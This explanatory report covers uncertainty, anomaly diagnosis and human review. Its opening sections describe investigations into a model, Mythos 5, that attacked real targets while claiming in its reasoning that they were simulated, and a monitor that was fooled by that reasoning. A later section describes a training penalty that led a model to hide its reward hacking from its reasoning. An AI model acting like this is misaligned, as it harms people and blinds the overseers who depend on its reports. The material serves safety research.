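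Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Like Anthropic's replays, this is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake.

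The two sets of replays differ on one point. In Anthropic's experiment, telling Mythos 5 outright that a system was real stopped it from using its original route, but in AISI's, a statement about the target had no such effect. The scenarios were different, and the results with scope reminders suggest that the timing of a statement may also matter.

Both investigations have a weakness because the replays really were simulated. A model that writes "this is a simulation" during a replay is right, even if its reasons are bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation could do the same things to real people.

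### Better behaviour in newer models

In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic thinks that changes in training explain much of the improvement. It had removed some exercises that teach models to respect limits when training Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake. To test the effect, it compared Mythos 5 with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This supports the explanation, although Anthropic could not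 identify a single root cause for the behaviour.

Newer models may also behave better because they notice they are being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less in its replays but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations as disagreeing over what caused the improvement.

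A model that notices it is being tested might behave well because it expects someone to judge it, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A lower attack rate in simulation is therefore uncertain evidence about behaviour in the real world. Newer models also don't always have lower attack rates. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

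### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Automated monitors also have trouble interpreting unexpected behavior. Anthropic tested one that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review a model's records afterward. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

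Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because it misled the monitor in one incident but was essential in the other. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not make clear that anyone had been harmed.

### How much a clean result rules out

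These incidents were visible once someone looked at the right records, but dangerous tendencies that have not yet appeared are harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment, a tendency to act against what the developers intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed if it ran through all of a model's behaviour. As a limitation, the company notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

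METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not that the safeguards or training were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

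This second doubt matters because a clean result is weaker evidence the more often the test would miss a real fault, as with the closure test on the mountain station's software. If a model has, say, a 10% chance of a dangerous tendency, a clean result lowers that to about 0.1% when the tests miss one case in 100, but only to about 5% when they miss half. Anthropic's own tests have missed a real problem, since those it ran before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the incidents.

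The METR review also has limits. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. For a separate investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its records, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let its employees share confidential information.

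## How can a system report its uncertainty instead of hiding it?

METR published its doubts about Anthropic's methods along with its conclusion, so readers could decide how much weight to give that conclusion. Automated pipelines often pass on only the conclusion, so a cause that one program rated 60% likely may reach the next program, or the person at the end, as a fact.

### Where the uncertainty goes

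Many classifiers must choose a label from a fixed list, even when none fits. In June 2026, Vanderbilt Health gave the example of a neural network trained to distinguish African mammals. The network has no "unknown" label, so it may confidently call a South American jaguar a leopard. Bayes' rule has the same weakness when the true cause is not among the hypotheses.

Other pipelines delete outliers. If the mountain station's software discards every April reading below −10 °C, the record will show a mild evening with a short gap, whether or not the cold was real. The remaining readings also vary less than the originals, so the thermometer looks more reliable than it is.

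Filling in missing values can have a similar effect. Suppose a sensor works for 50 hours out of 100, and the software fills the other 50 with the average of the readings it has. The average doesn't change, but if a later program treats all 100 values as independent measurements, it will calculate a margin of error half as large as it should be. The filled-in values make the data look less spread out, and the program counts twice as many measurements as the sensor made.

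A number can also lose its margin of error between steps. Suppose a forecasting program estimates tonight's low at 1 °C, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The chance of frost is then 31%, and many fruit growers would want a warning. If the warning program receives only "1 °C" and checks whether that is below zero, it will send no warning.

Programs can report their uncertainty by marking the values they remove or fill in, keeping the originals, and passing on a range or a probability with each estimate.

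### Noise and lack of knowledge

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from random variation in measurements and events. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether anyone has checked a thermometer against a reliable one.

Random error and constant bias need different remedies. If noise shifts each of a thermometer's readings by about 0.2 degrees, averaging 100 independent readings reduces that error to about 0.02 degrees. If the thermometer also reads too high or too low by an unknown constant amount, averaging won't reduce that error, but one comparison with a good thermometer could remove most of it.

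A single percentage doesn't show whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. A 50% chance of heads can describe a fair coin, about which there is nothing more to learn, or a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Similarly, an engineer who receives a diagnosis with 60% confidence can't tell whether another hour of investigation would raise the figure. A more useful report would name the missing information, such as the date of the last calibration.

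### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of cases in which it turns out to be right. Of all the diagnoses that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every level of confidence c that the system uses,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Engineers can test this by grouping past diagnoses by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. They can often correct the figures too. If diagnoses with a stated confidence of 90% were right only 70% of the time, the system can report 70% in future. Without such a check, a score like AnomalyMatch's can only rank cases.

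A calibrated system can still be useless. If 30% of a station's alarms come from faults, a program that gives every alarm a 30% probability of coming from a fault is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which alarm to look at first.

Very high confidence is also hard to check. Diagnoses made with 99.6% confidence should be wrong four times in 1,000, so a hundred past cases are too few to reliably distinguish 99.6% accuracy from 99%. And if those cases were all broken sensors, they are a poor guide to how well the system will diagnose a new kind of software fault.

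### When to decline to answer

Abstention means declining to give an answer and saying so, often by passing the case to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard rule for it in 1970. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention d. If the best available answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer only when

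p ≥ 1 − d

If sending an alarm to an engineer is a tenth as bad as making a wrong diagnosis, the system should answer only when its diagnosis is at least 90% likely to be right. Suppose its diagnoses are 98% likely to be right for 60 alarms and 70% likely for another 40. Answering all 100 would produce about 13 mistakes. Sending the less certain 40 to an engineer would leave about one mistake. With each referral counted as a tenth of a mistake, the total would fall from 13.2 to 5.2.

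Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A system that assigned 99% confidence to its answers on those 40 alarms would answer them all and make about 12 mistakes. Choosing d can also be difficult, because the right value depends on how busy and reliable the engineers are.

Vanderbilt Health's jaguar example comes from its announcement of TRUECAM, software that lets existing AI systems abstain when they classify cancer from tissue images. TRUECAM checks for images unlike those the underlying system was trained on. It also removes uninformative regions, such as normal or badly stained tissue, which can dominate a slide. If a case is still too difficult, it abstains so that a pathologist can decide.

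Researchers from Vanderbilt and Hong Kong tested TRUECAM mainly on distinguishing types of lung cancer. They used it with five underlying AI models on slides from two research consortia and a Hong Kong hospital, and on images deliberately chosen to be out of scope. According to Vanderbilt Health, the error rates reliably met targets set in advance. The announcement doesn't include the share of slides sent to pathologists. Hospitals would need that figure, because a system can meet almost any accuracy target by answering only the easiest cases.

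### Putting a number on strangeness

A detector can also report how unusual an observation is on a scale with a known meaning, even if its raw scores have none. To do this, engineers set aside n normal items that the detector did not learn from, called the calibration set, and score them all. The conformal p-value of a new item is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

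If the calibration set has 999 readings and four of them score at least as high as the new one, p = (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.005.

If the new reading is normal, it is one of 1,000 normal readings, and its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. Its chance of being in the top five is therefore five in 1,000. This is true however good the detector is, though a bad detector will often fail to give real anomalies a low p-value.

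The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 readings would be just as likely in any other order. Weather data easily break this assumption. If the calibration set came from July, an ordinary January night would look anomalous. A software update that changes the scores of normal readings would also break the assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, a p-value threshold of 0.005 will flag about 50 of 10,000 normal items. If the batch also contains 20 real anomalies and the detector catches them all, about 50 of its 70 alarms (71%) will be false. A p-value of 0.005 therefore does not mean that an item has a 0.5% chance of being normal.

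### Controlling false discoveries

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the items a system flags. The usual way to limit it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The software sorts the p-values of all m items from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most

k × α ÷ m

where α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the k items with the lowest p-values. The threshold is strict when few items look odd and looser when many do. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that conformal p-values allow exact control of the false discovery rate.

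The calibration set has to be large enough, though. With α at 10% and a batch of 10,020 items, the procedure can flag items with a p-value of 0.001 only if at least about 100 items have p-values that low. With 999 calibration items, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and only the 20 anomalies and about ten normal items would reach it, so the procedure would flag nothing. With 99,999 calibration items, the anomalies could have p-values as low as 0.00001, and the procedure would flag about 22 items, two of them false alarms.

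These rates are averages. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values in a batch depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains too few high-scoring normal items, every p-value in the batch may be too low. In the example with 999 calibration readings, the average was 50 false alarms, but roughly one calibration set in ten would give fewer than 25 and another one in ten more than 80.

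Bates and colleagues call the basic guarantee "relatively weak" in this respect and offer a second kind of p-value with a guarantee for the particular data in use. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of false discoveries. This matters to a laboratory screening a single library of possible drugs, because it pays for the failures in that screen, whatever the average over many screens would be.

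Like any other anomaly score, a p-value measures how strange an observation is and does not identify its cause.

### A diagnosis that stays open

A report can leave the interpretation open without being vague. Suppose both mountain thermometers have plunged, and a fault in their shared software has an 80% probability and a real event 20%. If past lists of causes missed the true one 5% of the time, a diagnostic program could send the engineers this:

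| Possible cause | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in shared software | 76% | Both stations use the same code and dropped together | The code gave normal readings earlier that day | Enter 5 °C and see what comes out |
| Sharp cold front | 19% | The drop appeared in two valleys | Fronts this sharp come about once in eleven years | Read a thermometer that doesn't use the code |
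| None of these | 5% | Past lists missed one cause in 20 | Nothing specific | Compare the loggers' original output with the published values |

The program should also keep the original readings, as NASA's software did with the low ozone values.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports somewhat like this for failures in a large data centre. A coordinating agent proposes two to four possible causes and breaks each one down into claims that can be checked. Other agents, specialising in areas such as storage or networks, look up measurements and judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. Each judgement has a confidence between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies by 1.5, 1 or 0.75 depending on the claim's priority. A cause's score is its total support minus its total contradiction.

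JustDiag can close a case as resolved or provisionally resolved, request more evidence, or mark the case as stalled. The report on a stalled case still gives the leading cause, the alternatives, the conflicting findings and the next check to make.

In one incident, a server became overloaded during a surge of connections, and its disk slowed down. Either the surge had caused the overload, or a slow disk had made the connections pile up. A version of JustDiag without the structured comparison of causes attributed the overload to the disk and marked the case resolved. The full version favoured the surge, as the data centre's engineers had in their own account. But it marked the case as stalled, because one finding was in conflict and nobody had run a check that would separate the leading cause from its nearest rival.

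The leading cause in that stalled case scored 67.3, while JustDiag reported another case as "resolved" with a cause that scored 18.7. The scores are not probabilities, and they can grow simply because agents make more judgements.

The resolved case was also less settled than it looked. JustDiag gave a saturated disk as the cause and listed no important conflicts, but the engineers identified a burst of network traffic as the cause. JustDiag had considered a busy processor and memory swapping as rival explanations, but neither included the traffic as the origin. This is an example of the bad lot problem, and because JustDiag has no "none of these" entry, its report did not indicate that the engineers' explanation might be missing from the list.

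Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents and had GPT-5.4 grade the diagnoses against the engineers' accounts. JustDiag averaged 57.7 points, compared with 51.0 for the version without the structured comparison, and took 457 seconds per case instead of 316. The standard deviation across incidents was about 20 points, so the higher average is only moderate evidence of better diagnoses. Only three cases stalled, which is too few to show whether JustDiag stalls when it would otherwise have been wrong.

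A smaller test on ten incidents shows why a report has to include its evidence. When the researchers removed the links between findings and measurements, a reader had far less to check the diagnoses against, yet the grade for the diagnosis fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The grade for the reasoning record fell from 53.8 to 35.4.

### Making errors visible

A silent error is a wrong result delivered with no sign that anything failed. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the work of DS-STAR, an agent that answers questions from collections of data files and repeatedly verifies its own work. On 1,054 tasks, 580 of its runs scored zero, and 405 of those delivered a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting a problem. One task was to put two top-five lists side by side. The agent paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a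 tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

The researchers' system, RADAR, requires an agent to state which tables each operation will use and how. RADAR also records what the agent has seen of each table, including whether it has seen all of a column or only a sample, and compares this record with the agent's statement before the operation runs.

For example, an agent may search for "United States" in a column of countries. If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values and they are only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the search and shows the agent both values. If the agent has seen only part of the column, RADAR allows the search, because "United States" might appear in the rest. RADAR would also stop the 25-row table until the agent explained how to match the rows or confirmed that it wanted every combination. When a search finds nothing, RADAR adds diagnostic information but lets the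 agent decide, since an empty result can be correct.

With the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289. The number of runs that delivered no result also fell, from 84 to 24, so the reduction did not come from refusing more tasks. Silent errors rose to 377 when the researchers switched off the checks, and to 409 when they instead removed the part of RADAR that finds relevant data and records where it came from.

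Among delivered results, the checks reduced errors in combining or reshaping data from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR can establish that a value doesn't exist in a column, but this won't reveal that an agent is analysing the wrong year, because the values for that year do exist. At the mountain station, a check of this kind could catch a misspelled station name but not the false belief that the logger reports Fahrenheit.

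Overall, about 28% of the results RADAR delivered were still silently wrong. The true figure may be higher, because Yan and colleagues examined only runs that scored zero and so did not count mistakes in partly correct answers.

### Rewards for guessing

Some silent errors begin when a language model guesses instead of abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares such models to students facing a hard exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is more than abstaining scores even when p is 1%.

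If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores zero, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of nine points raises the threshold to 90%. This is Chow's rule expressed as exam marks. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of the tests that dominate public rankings, because adding new hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

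According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so their ratings may also reward a model more for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Better incentives could help only if models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models do, since they are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof that no language model can answer every possible input correctly, but the proof does not rule out a model that abstains more often when it is likely to be wrong.

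Accuracy rankings can also hide guessing. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy counts only right answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as an admission of ignorance.

A model that knows more can be less safe to rely on without checking. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, guesses wrongly on 24 of the others, and declines to answer the remaining 16. Of its 84 answers, 29% are wrong. Another model knows only 50 answers, but it guesses wrongly on just two of the other questions and declines the remaining 48, so 4% of its 52 answers are wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put the first model ahead, but a pipeline with nobody to check each answer would probably do better with the second.

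### A penalty that hid the evidence

Training can also discourage a model from disclosing what it has done. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

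If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model disclosed in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while the number it did not disclose rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though the exact figures come from one small run. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

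Monitoring would suffer if developers penalised models for what they write in their reasoning. A penalty like Google's could have removed the reasoning that let Anthropic's monitor catch the internal research model, without changing the model's behaviour. A company that judged its diagnostic agents by how few open problems they reported would run a similar risk, because the agents might leave problems out of their reports without solving them.

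### Uncertainty about meaning

Probabilities suit questions with a definite but unknown answer, but some questions may not have one. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises such an objection by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues. They accept that it is useful to say an infection is "70% likely to be bacterial". But a teacher may have to decide whether a student has misunderstood a text or has read it from the perspective of a different culture, and a doctor who suspects domestic abuse may have to judge whether asking about it would put the patient at risk. Delacroix and colleagues argue that such situations allow several legitimate interpretations, and that a percentage would make them look clearer than they are.

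They would prefer a system that presents the plausible interpretations and points out where someone has to make an ethical judgement. They also want whole professions, rather than engineers, to decide how AI systems in their field should express uncertainty. They concede that this would take longer than installing a finished product.

The objection hardly affects a broken thermometer, because the wire is either broken or it isn't. It does affect the investigation of Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and more replays would not settle that disagreement. They could still report how often the model carried on in the replays, since that figure is the same under any definition of belief.

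Other systems can separate facts from meaning in the same way. For the $52 taxi fares, a program could give the probability that the airport's flat rate applied. It could then explain that such a trip is an anomaly for someone studying metered fares but not for someone looking for fraud. This separation would still be necessary if experts voted on the meaning. If seven out of ten teachers accept a student's interpretation, the 70% measures agreement among the teachers, not the probability that the interpretation is right.

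Whether someone is hurting the patient is also largely a question of fact, and a calibrated estimate could help the doctor notice a case they would otherwise miss. The doctor would still have to decide how to raise the subject safely.

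## Do human reviewers interpret anomalies well?

When a system does not diagnose a case, it usually passes it to a person. That person may know things that the pipeline doesn't record, but people also get tired, overlook rare events and accept wrong advice. How often this happens depends partly on how their employers organise the work.

### Ten thousand alarms for 95 anomalies

Suppose a detector screens a million items, of which 100 are real anomalies. It catches 95% of the anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal items. That produces 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alarms are real. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alarm would need about 505 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work, to review them all.

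Cutting the detector's false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the review work to about 55 hours, but more than nine in ten alarms would still be false. Accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer, since someone who dismissed all 10,094 alarms without reading them would be right 99% of the time.

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms may become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that more than 80% need no action. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 69 of 92 nurses and nursing technicians surveyed in São Paulo said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

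Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how quickly staff responded to monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The monitors raised 396,011 alarms in two months. About 85% were technical, meaning that the monitor could not read a vital sign, typically because of a presumed sensor fault such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, which rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for about every five additional alarms an hour.

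In interviews, staff described ignoring alarms when several sounded at once, and one nurse compared the monitors to the boy who cried wolf. The response times suggest that staff prioritized the most urgent alarms and let the others wait. But staff could confirm an alarm without interpreting it correctly, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were false or whether any delay harmed a patient.

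Security analysts, who check alerts about possible attacks on computer systems, cope with alert fatigue in ways that attackers can exploit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the software's severity scores. Like other anomaly scores, these can be low for a serious attack that looks ordinary, so analysts may never examine it carefully.

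A language model can shorten the analysts' queue, but it may discard real attacks along with the false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model read each alert with background on the staff and machines involved. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included a real attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught from the queue entirely.

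High accuracy can hide missed attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 35 alerts from a public dataset with 97.1% accuracy. It correctly dismissed all 30 false alarms but also dismissed one of the five real attacks.

### Overlooking what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they look at every item. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what proportion of each batch was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

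Calling an ambiguous cell normal is partly reasonable when cancer is rare. By Bayes' rule, the cell is then less likely to be cancerous, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call it normal. But minimizing mistakes is the wrong aim when missing a cancer does far more harm than taking a second look.

Adding reviewers made the problem worse. If each of three independent reviewers has a 51.1% chance of missing a cancerous cell, a majority vote misses it 51.6% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. In the students' data, the miss rate at 10% prevalence rose as the researchers increased the number of judgements per image from one to seven. When prevalence was less extreme, voting reduced errors.

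Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The app mixed these cells with images whose answers were known, which it used to give feedback. When the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

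Asking for probabilities helped too. With feedback at 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of cancerous cells. In another version, participants gave probabilities, and the researchers used the images with known answers to correct both the individual answers and the group averages. This cut the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The correction worked because the groups had consistently set their probabilities too low. It requires solved cases, which a new kind of anomaly doesn't have.

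### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested both with a Microsoft agent that checks suspicious emails. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups to judge queues of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved. Because the agent had made no errors on the original emails, Bono planted two false verdicts in each queue, with plausible reasons. One labeled a harmless email malicious, and the other cleared a malicious email.

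| Agent's verdict | Same verdict from analysts without the agent | Same verdict from analysts who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Analysts who saw the agent's accusations still investigated them, and spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than analysts without the agent. But they accepted its clearances much more readily, whether right or wrong. Bono had told them that 95% of clearances were correct but only 80% of accusations were, so it made sense to trust the clearances more, but it meant they missed nearly half of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared.

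Faulty AI advice can mislead doctors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice.

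The average covers all six cases, so the drop in the three affected ones was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

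Other studies find much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting 29 wrong answers but abandoning 38 right ones. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

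People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger among paid online participants with little at stake. Professionals therefore don't necessarily defer to a machine, though Bono's analysts were professionals doing a realistic task.

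Effort and the machine's reputation also affect how well people review its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a better AI system read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Improving a diagnostic system may therefore make its remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch.

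### When an explanation helps the reviewer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that automatic explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

If a program attributes the mountain station's −15 °C to a double unit conversion, an engineer can test that in a minute by entering 5 °C. With an explanation such as "the readings resemble previous sensor faults", the engineer has to investigate from the beginning or accept the explanation without checking it.

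In *Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation*, Kim, Locke and colleagues describe a year's work with a company whose software tracks manufacturers' chemical use. When experts could not explain an anomaly, they asked why the model had flagged it, and the only available answer was that the value was rare. Kim and colleagues warn that experts in this position may rely on the model's explanation and let it change their idea of what counts as an anomaly. The paper reports experience at one company and does not measure how often this happens.

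Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The reviewer then has an independent judgement to compare with the AI's, but must do the whole task each time.

An easier method is to warn reviewers about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial does not show which of the two additions helped, and the light could turn green for an error that all the models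 share.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) saw a problem in asking people to supervise automated factories and power stations and take over when something went wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, including diagnosing faults that nobody anticipated.

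Operators of an automated plant lose practice at controlling it by hand. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. An operator who controls a plant by hand also knows its current state. Bainbridge notes that such operators might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without that understanding while the plant is behaving strangely.

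Even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

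In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Recent evidence on whether skills fade comes largely from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a video screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors detected a precancerous growth in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they started working with such a system and in 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The study was observational, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that factors other than AI might explain the fall (*The use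 of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

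The Norwegian result is evidence against a rapid, general loss of skill, but it does not rule one out, because the margins of error for both groups include a fall of about five percentage points. Both studies measured detection and did not test diagnosis of unfamiliar faults. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to diagnosis, which takes more knowledge and comes up less often.

### How teams work out what went wrong

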